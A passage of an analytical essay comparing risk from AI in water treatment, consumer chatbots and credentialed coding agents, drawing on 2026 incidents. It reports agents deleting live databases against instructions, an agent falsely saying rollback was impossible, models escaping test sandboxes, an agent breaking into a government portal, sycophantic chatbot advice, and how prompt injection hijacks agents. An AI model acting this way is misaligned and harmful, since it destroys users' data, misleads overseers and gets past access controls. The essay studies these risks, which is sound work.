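| Plymouth, Minnesota | Cellular links to two water towers and several sewage pumping stations | Normal service, with no change in water levels or quality |
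| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Automated water controls | Service continued under contingency procedures |
| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Not disclosed | Service continued |
| Nine systems in Michigan | Not disclosed | All kept operating safely |

LevelBlue found no confirmed harm to water quality in Minnesota and no public report that the intruders had tried to change chemical doses there. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) goes further, reporting that CISA saw no significant disruption and describing the attacks as mostly attempts at reconnaissance and access. That is hard to reconcile with flooding, boil-water notices and a city relying on its water tower. The attacks disrupted service in a few places, though nobody has reported any illness or contamination.

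The best-known case of attempted water poisoning may not have been an attack. In February 2021, the local sheriff announced that an intruder had taken over a computer at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, and raised the set point for sodium hydroxide, which makes water less acidic, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it. In 2023 the former city manager called the episode a non-event and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar is poor evidence about hackers, but it illustrates how easily a single entry on a screen can raise a chemical's set point to 111 times the normal level.

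A clearer example of damage through set points comes from outside the water sector and involved a very simple kind of write access, to the temperature settings of fridges and freezers. On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders changed these settings at about 700 French shops and other commercial sites, according to Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές*. Some units went from −27 °C to more than 50 °C. Large amounts of food spoiled, and the attack led to at least 15 fires.

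### What limited the harm in the water attacks

According to the FBI notice, the damage at each utility depended on the model of controller, what it did, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Being able to switch to manual operation made a visible difference. In Braham, public works staff noticed the well malfunctioning and isolated the affected system, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. In Plymouth, staff disconnected the affected equipment and used manual procedures until communications returned on Tuesday 28 July.

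Operators also need time to notice an attack. LevelBlue describes a separate attack on 23 July in Saint-Noël, Quebec, in which malicious activity began at about 7:30 a.m. and the plant's operator detected it shortly after 8:00. In the coagulant example above, a rate limit would have kept the dose below its cap for that long.

Utilities also need staff who know how to run a plant manually. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation, which is especially important at plants like K-water's, where a model normally sets the doses.

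Stored water gave Braham time. If a town's tower holds 1,000 cubic metres and residents use 25 an hour, the tower lasts 40 hours after the plant stops, or 60 if people cut their use by a third. The height of the water also maintains pressure without a pump or controller. A height of 30 metres gives about 3 bar, which is enough for ordinary household use.

But a tower protects people much better from a plant that has stopped than from one that keeps running with the wrong dose. In the second case, the tower gradually fills with badly treated water and only allows some time for tests to find the problem. Most of the disclosed effects in July were of the first kind, since the intruders mainly locked operators out. The good outcome is therefore weak evidence that storage would contain a dosing attack or the failure of a dosing model.

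The size of the towns also helped. Braham has fewer than 2,000 residents, so even a complete failure there would affect far fewer people than one at K-water's Hwaseong plant. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo, quoted by SecureWorld, argues that water systems are so scattered and varied that a successful attack on one small utility doesn't become a broad public threat. However, CISA's alert warned that the intruders were targeting "water entities of all sizes". In Plymouth, which has about 80,000 residents, service continued because staff could work by hand.

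The FBI found similar network set-ups, supplied by outside contractors, at several of the victims, and warned that intruders who succeeded at one site could repeat the attack elsewhere. Such similarities could cause a common-mode failure even without a shared AI model. A utility could train a separate model for every river, as K-water appears to do, and still have this weakness if one contractor had connected all its plants in the same way.

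### Who was responsible

The US agencies attribute the campaign in AA26-097A to a group affiliated with Iran, and they think it escalated in response to the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel. They have not publicly attributed the late-July wave to anyone, and the FBI notice refers only to "malicious cyber actors".

LevelBlue considers Iranian involvement a credible hypothesis because the timing and targets are similar. But the late-July intruders went after two older Rockwell controllers that the advisory doesn't name. The same group may have widened its targets, or someone else may have used similar methods.

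In August, news outlets reported that two groups, APT IRAN and CyberAv3ngers, had claimed the Minnesota attack, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). The AA26-097A advisory lists "APT Iran" as another name for CyberAv3ngers, so this may be one claim rather than two. Such claims are also weak evidence, because these groups want publicity. In July, for example, a pro-Russian group said it had broken into an Ontario water system, but LevelBlue could find no confirmation.

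Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, calls the attacks Iranian outright. In November, NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* still described the link as suspected. Whether Iran was responsible matters more for the probability of future attacks than for how much damage each could do, since a state at war may keep attacking water systems even if it earns nothing from the attacks. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, testified in November that Iranian attacks had historically been localized and caused minimal damage, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). He also warned that weak security could have devastating consequences.

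### AI on the attacker's side

Neither AA26-097A nor the 30 July notices from the FBI and CISA mention AI. This doesn't prove the intruders worked without it, because a script written by a model can look much like one written by a person.

A separate joint advisory from August, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), does describe unnamed actors using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers in water, energy and several other sectors. The agencies report no damage so far, but judge that the actors are studying their targets and preparing for later attacks. One of the Siemens series also appears in the July update to AA26-097A, but the NSA advisory doesn't connect the two campaigns.

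The NSA advisory warns that AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to write working attack tools. In the notation used earlier, this raises p, the chance that somebody attacks a given plant. It may have less effect on s, the severity, because a good script in the hands of a weak attacker doesn't change the plant's pumps, relays and water towers. The attacker can use a general-purpose assistant. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that an intruder at a Mexican water utility used Claude in this way in January 2026.

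AI inside the plant poses a different risk because it changes what an intruder finds there and can fail without any intruder. A utility that removed every AI model from its controls would be no safer from AI-written scripts if its controllers stayed on the open internet.

The agencies' main defences work whether a person or a model wrote the script. The first is to take controllers off the public internet and route any remote access through a secure gateway. Some controllers also have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to their program when set to "run". The switch is an independent check in the sense used earlier, because no software can turn it. Staff have to inspect the program first, since the switch also locks in any changes an intruder has already made. The switch protects only the program. Operators still need to change set points, so an intruder who reaches an operator's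 screen may be able to change them too.

### What the attacks imply for plants with AI

The attacks are good evidence for one part of the access hypothesis. Write access to pumps and valves was enough to cause physical damage, even though the controllers had no training compute. The attacks also count against treating "water supply" as a single category of risk, because results within that domain ranged from no interruption to a stopped treatment plant, depending largely on what each controller could do and whether staff could take over.

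However, people directed these attacks, apparently to cause disruption, and a dosing model has no such aim. The attacks give some idea of how much harm a given level of access allows, but not of how often a model with that access would cause it.

Nor does it follow that adding AI to a plant leaves the risk unchanged. For any plant,

expected harm with AI = expected harm without AI + change caused by the AI,

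and the 2026 attacks are evidence only about the first term on the right. The second could be positive. A model brings its own failures, such as drift, and its data links and supplier connections may give intruders more ways in. If operators lose practice at setting doses, an attack that would have been a nuisance could also become more severe. But the change could be negative if a model that detects anomalies notices an altered program or an impossible reading before the staff do. Measuring it would require incident rates from similar plants with and without AI, and the federal notices contain no such comparison.

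The attacks also showed a practical problem with measuring risk by access, which, unlike training compute, can be hard for even the plant's owner to establish. CISA warned that the exposed connections included cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed and that might not be documented. Some utilities may therefore not have known who could reach their pumps.

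## Consumer assistants without access to equipment: harm through the number of users

An assistant that only produces text can't open a valve or change a chlorine dose. Someone has to act on its answer, and that person can ignore it, check it or ask a doctor. This reasoning doesn't cover assistants that act through tools and accounts, or people who use an assistant to break into industrial systems.

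Chat-only assistants reach many people. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 to 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google's Gemini and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* cautions against comparing monthly counts with weekly ones. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to OpenAI figures cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

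### Health advice and the people who follow it

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was unhealthy and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, over 200 times the top of the normal range. He had hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered.

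How much ChatGPT contributed is uncertain, because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap, but the doctors think the advice the man read probably concerned some other use, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been correct for that use, and the man applied it to food.

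Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her seizure medicine, lamotrigine. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026). Wan had lost her job and feared that the drug was slowing her speech. When she asked about a lower dose, ChatGPT's replies encouraged her, and it later produced schedules that cut the dose to zero within weeks. Her neurologist told the Times he would not have considered any reduction, according to Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*. Wan raised worries about the plan at least 158 times. Some replies advised her to talk to a medical professional, but many did not, even when she described worrying symptoms.

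The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medicine. Her parents are suing OpenAI, which has not yet answered in court. The company says it has since discontinued the model she used. No one can prove from the logs that the advice killed her. But a test after her death found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest effective level, so the case for a causal link is much stronger than in the bromide poisoning.

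Her parents also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the plan from her doctors and praised her for declining a blood test that could have exposed it. If so, the assistant weakened the checks that might have saved her. A dosing model can't talk an operator out of running a jar test, but an assistant may persuade a user who has come to trust it over months to skip a test, so the user is not a fully independent check on its advice.

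### Distress that ChatGPT meets and distress it causes

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.15 percent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users at the time, those shares came to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, with some overlap between the groups.

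These are still the figures usually cited. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* cited the estimate of over a million in May 2026. News coverage of OpenAI's first report on teenage users, in October 2026, gives the time they spend on ChatGPT but no rate of distress. Applying the 2025 rate to today's 1.2 billion users would give 1.8 million people a week, though both the users and the models have changed since then.

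OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, partly because signs this rare are hard to count. A rate of 0.15 percent means 150 people among 100,000 users. If the estimate were a plain count of flagged users, and the detection system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who had no such thoughts, about 100 of the 150 would be false alarms. *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that OpenAI's classifier sometimes makes the opposite error, underestimating how serious a message is.

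Even a perfect count would not be a count of people whom ChatGPT had harmed. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and a service with over a billion users will meet a large number of them. The quantity that matters for risk is a difference:

harm caused = harm to users with the assistant − harm to the same people without it.

Nobody can observe the last term directly. If one user in 10,000 would die by suicide each year without ChatGPT, which is close to the worldwide rate, there would be 100,000 such deaths a year among a billion users. Raising or lowering that rate by 1 percent would cause or prevent 1,000 deaths a year. Either effect would be far larger than the number of publicly known deaths, but could be hidden by ordinary variation from year to year.

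It is also hard to tell in individual cases whether a chatbot caused harm. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused her distress. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, describe ChatGPT as his "suicide coach". OpenAI replies that he had shown risk factors long before he began using it, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*. Both could be right, since a bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk.

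Psychiatrists have the same difficulty with delusions. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear how often chatbots bring on a new psychosis and how often they worsen an existing illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania began with drug use. A chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, so it may have worsened the episode.

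There is also evidence of benefit, though it is mostly testimony. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, calls many of the benefits "real and increasingly visible", but warns that a minority of users drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Measuring the benefit or the harm would require comparing similar people with and without an assistant, because one man's account or one lawsuit is not enough to measure either.

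The quality of the replies is easier to measure, and it has improved. Clinicians who rated difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm for OpenAI found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time across all mental health topics. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of responses, against 86 percent for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Harm to users may not have fallen as much as the rate of responses that broke the policies.

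OpenAI also lets adult users name a trusted contact, whom it alerts if its trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm. It aims to complete each review within an hour. A similar system that alerts parents about teenagers may be less dependable. The non-profit Common Sense Media found that these alerts often came late or not at all, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI disputes the result and says much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active.

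### One update for hundreds of millions of people

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The fault came from the last stage of training, in which the model writes replies, a set of signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

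OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, but this precaution failed because they liked it. Some expert testers felt the update was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. Like the simulated chlorine controllers, the update scored well on measures that left out something important.

OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for four or five days. Central control spread the fault quickly, but it also let OpenAI undo the fault everywhere within about a day. Improvements spread the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI gave all free users a new default model that made 62 percent fewer factual errors in the company's tests, according to Asianet Newsable's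 *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

The update was a common-mode failure in the sense used for the water plants. OpenAI has published no estimate of how many people it harmed, but most users probably never acted on a bad reply. People supplied by a plant that misdosed its water would drink it without knowing that anything had changed, so they could not choose to avoid it.

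The episode fits poorly with the compute hypothesis. The versions before and after the update differed only in late-stage training, so their training compute was probably almost the same, yet OpenAI considered one of them unfit for continued use. The episode also fits poorly with the domain hypothesis, because the users of a general-purpose assistant choose the domain. OpenAI admits that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people had begun to use ChatGPT for it.

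GPT-4o continued to cause trouble after OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers after an outcry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. It finally withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, after finding the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose it on a given day, but that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people.

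### Expected harm and the worst event

The inputs in this comparison are invented, apart from the number of K-water's plants. Suppose an assistant has a billion users, each with a 1 in 10 million chance per year of serious harm that the assistant causes. The expected harm is

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100 people a year.

Suppose also that a water plant serves 500,000 people, that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a bad dose, and that a bad dose seriously harms 1 percent of the people it serves. One bad dose then harms 5,000 people, and the expected harm is

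5,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5 people a year,

or 21.5 a year across 43 such plants. On these numbers the assistant does nearly five times as much harm as the whole fleet.

The assistant's total expected harm is higher only because it has so many more users. The 43 plants serve 21.5 million people, so each customer's risk is one in a million per year, ten times the risk to each user of the assistant. If plants like these served a billion people, the expected number of people harmed would be 1,000 a year.

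Modest changes to the inputs reverse the order.

| Change to the inputs | Assistant, people harmed per year | 43 plants, people harmed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 21.5 |
| Assistant's chance of harm is 1 in 100 million | 10 | 21.5 |
| Each plant's chance of a bad dose is 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 215 |
| Each plant's chance of a bad dose is 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2.15 |
| A bad dose harms 5 percent of customers | 100 | 107.5 |

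With the other inputs unchanged, the two risks are equal if the assistant's chance of harm is about 1 in 47 million, or if each plant's chance of a bad dose is about 1 in 2,150.

The averages also don't show how the harm is spread across time and place. The assistant harms about 100 people every year, one at a time. If the plants fail separately, a bad dose occurs somewhere in the fleet about once in 230 years and harms 5,000 people in one place. If a single flaw affects all 43 plants at once, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance per year, it harms 215,000 people.

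One way to give large events extra weight is to raise the number of people harmed in each event to a power slightly above 1 before multiplying by the event's probability. With a power of 1.2, an event that harms 5,000 people counts as much as about 27,500 separate injuries.

| Power | Assistant | 43 plants failing separately | 43 plants failing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra weight) | 100 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
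| 1.2 | 100 | 118 | 251 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 1,520 | 9,970 |

Raising the harm from each event to a power of about 1.13, which gives disasters extra weight, is enough to rank the shared flaw above the assistant. Whether to add any such weight is partly an ethical question. One argument for it is that thousands of people poisoned in one city would overwhelm the hospitals, so each would get worse care, but an analyst could count that extra harm directly. An argument against it is that a heavy weight on disasters would shift money away from protecting people whom a chatbot's advice injures one at a time, even though their injuries are no less serious.

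An update can also make an assistant behave worse for a short time, as the GPT-4o update did. If an update made serious harm 100 times more likely for five days, it would harm about 137 people, using the inputs above. To harm 215,000 in the same five days, it would have to seriously injure about one user in 4,700. That isn't impossible, but the cases so far look nothing like it. They fit the access hypothesis, which predicts many separate harms and few large ones. The closest to exceptions are a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. The Wall Street Journal linked both, and at least seven suicides, to long ChatGPT conversations, but Digital Trends, which summarises the Journal's article, points out that such links don't establish cause.

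### Why incident counts can't settle the inputs

The number of known cases depends heavily on who collects them. By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots. As a crude estimate of one year's harm, 18 people would be just below the invented figure of 21.5 for the water plants, and 300 would be far above it. Neither figure is an annual count of proven harm. The lawsuits are ongoing and their claims are unproven, and some of the support group's cases don't involve ChatGPT.

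Both lists must also miss cases. The bromide poisoning became known because doctors recognised a rare condition and wrote about it, and the Wan case because a newspaper obtained the logs. A person who follows bad advice, falls ill and never mentions the chatbot does not appear on either list. People who follow good advice and stay well are also missing, so the lists contain almost nothing about harm prevented.

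Water plants, by contrast, have too few events to count. K-water's 43 plants have run with AI for about two years, or roughly 100 plant-years. Even if K-water could show that no bad dose had reached the public in that time, this would be weak evidence of safety. If each plant had a 3 percent chance of a bad dose every year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 plant-years without one. A clean record is therefore compatible with a risk 300 times the invented figure of 1 in 10,000, which would mean 6,450 people harmed a year instead of 21.5. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take 30,000 plant-years, or about 700 years with the present 43 plants.

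If a flaw affects every plant at once, a year of operating the fleet is only one trial, however many plants it has. A count of operator overrides at K-water's plants would be more informative, because near misses are more common than disasters, but that count is missing. OpenAI can count the conversations its systems flag, but it usually cannot find out what happened to the person afterwards.

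## Assistants given credentials: agents that damaged live systems

An AI agent with credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that a computer accepts as proof of permission) can delete a database, whereas the same model in a chat window can only recommend deleting it. Accidents with agents are therefore a useful comparison with the chatbot cases, because the model is roughly the same but has write access.

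The best-documented accidents happened at software companies, which lost data and working time, but no one's health was harmed. These accidents matter for infrastructure because a utility or hospital that gives an agent an account can make the same mistakes.

### A deletion during a freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary English. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted his live database, according to Tom's Hardware. This erased data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports.

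Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to alter code without permission. But nothing outside the model enforced the freeze, so the agent could still write to the database.

The agent also told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that restores an earlier version of an application, including its database. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. If a user had believed the agent, they might have spent weeks rebuilding records that one command could restore.

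Lemkin blamed the agent for ignoring orders. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. Because this change restricts access, it would help even if the model's behaviour never improved.

### The disputed Kiro disruption at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard.

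Amazon calls the interruption brief and says it affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. The Financial Times reported a second disruption involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon says that disruption didn't affect any customer-facing service.

Amazon employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the human operator and gave them the same permissions, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a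 customer-facing system*.

Amazon attributes the disruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which could have caused the same trouble with any tool or a manual change. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation, though it may be accurate. But the misconfigured role only explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, not why it chose deletion over a smaller change.

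### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings and customers. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when its login details failed to match. It found a token unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

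The volume held both the live database and the latest backups. Jeremy Crane, the founder, said he hadn't known that Railway stored the two together. The newest backup he could recover at first was three months old, so rental companies lost their recent reservations. PocketOS was offline for more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Other accounts describe only a partial recovery, perhaps because they were published earlier.

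Crane blames Cursor because its safety rules didn't prevent the deletion, but he blames Railway more because its system accepted the command without asking for confirmation. Other developers replied that user error could not be ruled out. Nearly everything known about the accident comes from Crane, who had a reason to blame his suppliers.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, according to Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data*. Many news stories called this a confession, but a model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation, which may not describe what produced the command. The Replit agent's wrong answer about the rollback is a reason to be careful with such statements.

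### How ordinary permissions lead to damage

An agent often works through its user's account and inherits all of that account's permissions. Engineers accumulate permissions over years and use only a few on a given day. A person fixing a spending dashboard is unlikely to delete its whole environment, so nobody notices that the account allows it. An agent trying different ways to finish a task may use a permission that the user had forgotten.

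An Ontario hospital had a small accident of this kind in 2024. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that a meeting agent made by Otter joined a discussion among physicians through a recurring calendar invitation and transcribed what they said about seven patients. It then emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. The agent needed only an old invitation and permission to send email.

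Hospitals may find such permissions hard to track. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 72 percent said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The survey was done for Imprivata, a digital security company with a commercial interest in the problem. Its chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, suggests credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. Short-lived credentials also limit the damage if another agent later finds them, as an agent found the token at PocketOS.

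Separating test systems from live ones works only if the credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, but a token the agent could reach worked on the live system. In the terms used earlier, the agent's contextual capabilities were limited to a test copy, but its reachable capabilities extended to the whole business.

Short commands can also do a lot of damage. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a community for machine-learning engineers, used Claude Code to move a website. According to Blaze Media, he gave the agent a file that had been missing, which listed parts of his infrastructure, and it deleted everything on the list. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

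Deletions like these take effect immediately, without the delay that stored water provides at a treatment plant. For a database, the closest equivalent to an interlock is a backup that the agent can't access with its credentials. A backup stored in the same volume as the original data is lost when that volume is deleted.

Crane complained that Railway's system didn't even require the user to type "DELETE". That step helps prevent accidental deletions by people, but an agent can type the word as easily as it can send the command. The confirmation has to come from someone other than the agent, or the system has to delay the deletion long enough for someone to cancel it.

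Asking the user to approve each action has a different weakness, which is that users can start approving requests out of habit. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 5,000 would destroy something. The user sees a dangerous request about once in 50 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones, and may well approve it too. Requiring approval only for deletions and other irreversible commands would make each request a clearer sign of danger. The published accounts of the Kiro case describe a process that required no second approval, and they don't show an engineer approving a bad request without reading it.

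### Instructions hidden in data

An agent can also go wrong through prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in an email, web page or file and the agent follows it after reading it. This can happen because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which text it should follow.

The person who planted the instruction needs no password, because the agent acts with its own permissions. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate authority for the wrong person. Bettelheim reports warnings that an outsider could take control of a physician's agent this way and have it look up sensitive information across a hospital's systems.

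None of the three accidents above involved prompt injection, according to the published accounts. But vulnerability to it distinguishes agents from embedded models. A false turbidity reading can change a dosing model's output, but it can't make the model search a file store or send an email. A false input to an agent can lead to any action the agent's credentials allow.

### Different models with the same access

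Evidence that Anthropic published when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 suggests that risk depends on the model as well as its access. The company had tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

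| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate for Mythos 5 is almost 13 times the rate for Mythos 5.2. The newer model is better at finding security flaws, so capability doesn't explain the difference. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in its searches for vulnerabilities. Between those two versions, the rate of going outside the sandbox fell from 21 to 3.1 percent. This result counts against the view that access alone explains the risk, but it doesn't support the compute hypothesis either. It suggests that a model's propensity to exceed its authorisation, which depends on how developers train it, is a separate factor.

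The figures are limited because the tests put models in an unusual position, where staying within bounds usually meant failing the task. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. It might overstep its bounds more often when it doesn't suspect a test.

Rates in real use look much lower. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took unwanted actions of this general kind in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, all apparently to finish the user's task. But a completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds. If each completion had a 0.01 percent chance of such an action, about 2 percent of 200-completion tasks would contain one. Most of those actions would probably do no damage.

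Access and propensity work together. For an agent that meets an obstacle, such as a failed login,

chance of damage = chance that it exceeds its authorisation × chance that nothing blocks the action × chance that the action is harmful.

Suppose agents meet 1,000 such obstacles and exceed their authorisation at the rates in Anthropic's test, with or without an independent check that blocks 95 percent of unauthorised actions.

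| Model | Unauthorised actions completed, no check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 390 | 19.5 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 31 | 1.6 |

In this example, the older model with a check completes fewer unauthorised actions than the newer model without one. The check is also easier to verify, since an engineer can test whether a credential opens a database. But the newer model reduces the remaining unauthorised actions by a factor of almost 13. An operator who looked only at permissions would miss that improvement, and also the danger if an update made the model worse.

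### When an agent gets past its limits

The calculation assumes that the check blocks every model equally well. An accident in Australia shows why it might not. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, without an account or password, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

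The damage appears to have been small. The portal holds only aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or deleted anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent had found a way around the blocks it met. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company didn't intend.

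OpenAI documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed the Australian agency, which had not detected the intrusion, on 10 September, 83 days after the event. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that summer that their models had entered other companies' systems without instructions to do so, according to KTVU's *AI models breaking into companies without human instruction raises alarm*.

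The agent officially had the same access to the portal as any member of the public, but it could reach more because it could find and use a flaw that ordinary visitors would not. A dosing model on the same network could not have done this. The case therefore supports a weaker form of the compute hypothesis, in which more capable models can turn the same permissions into more access. It also makes measuring access less useful in practice, because a list of an agent's permissions may understate what it can reach.

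The agent's access still limited the harm it could do, because the portal held no individual medical histories. The same agent would have caused a far worse accident at a hospital that stored patient records behind the same flaw.

### Could a script or a person have done the same?

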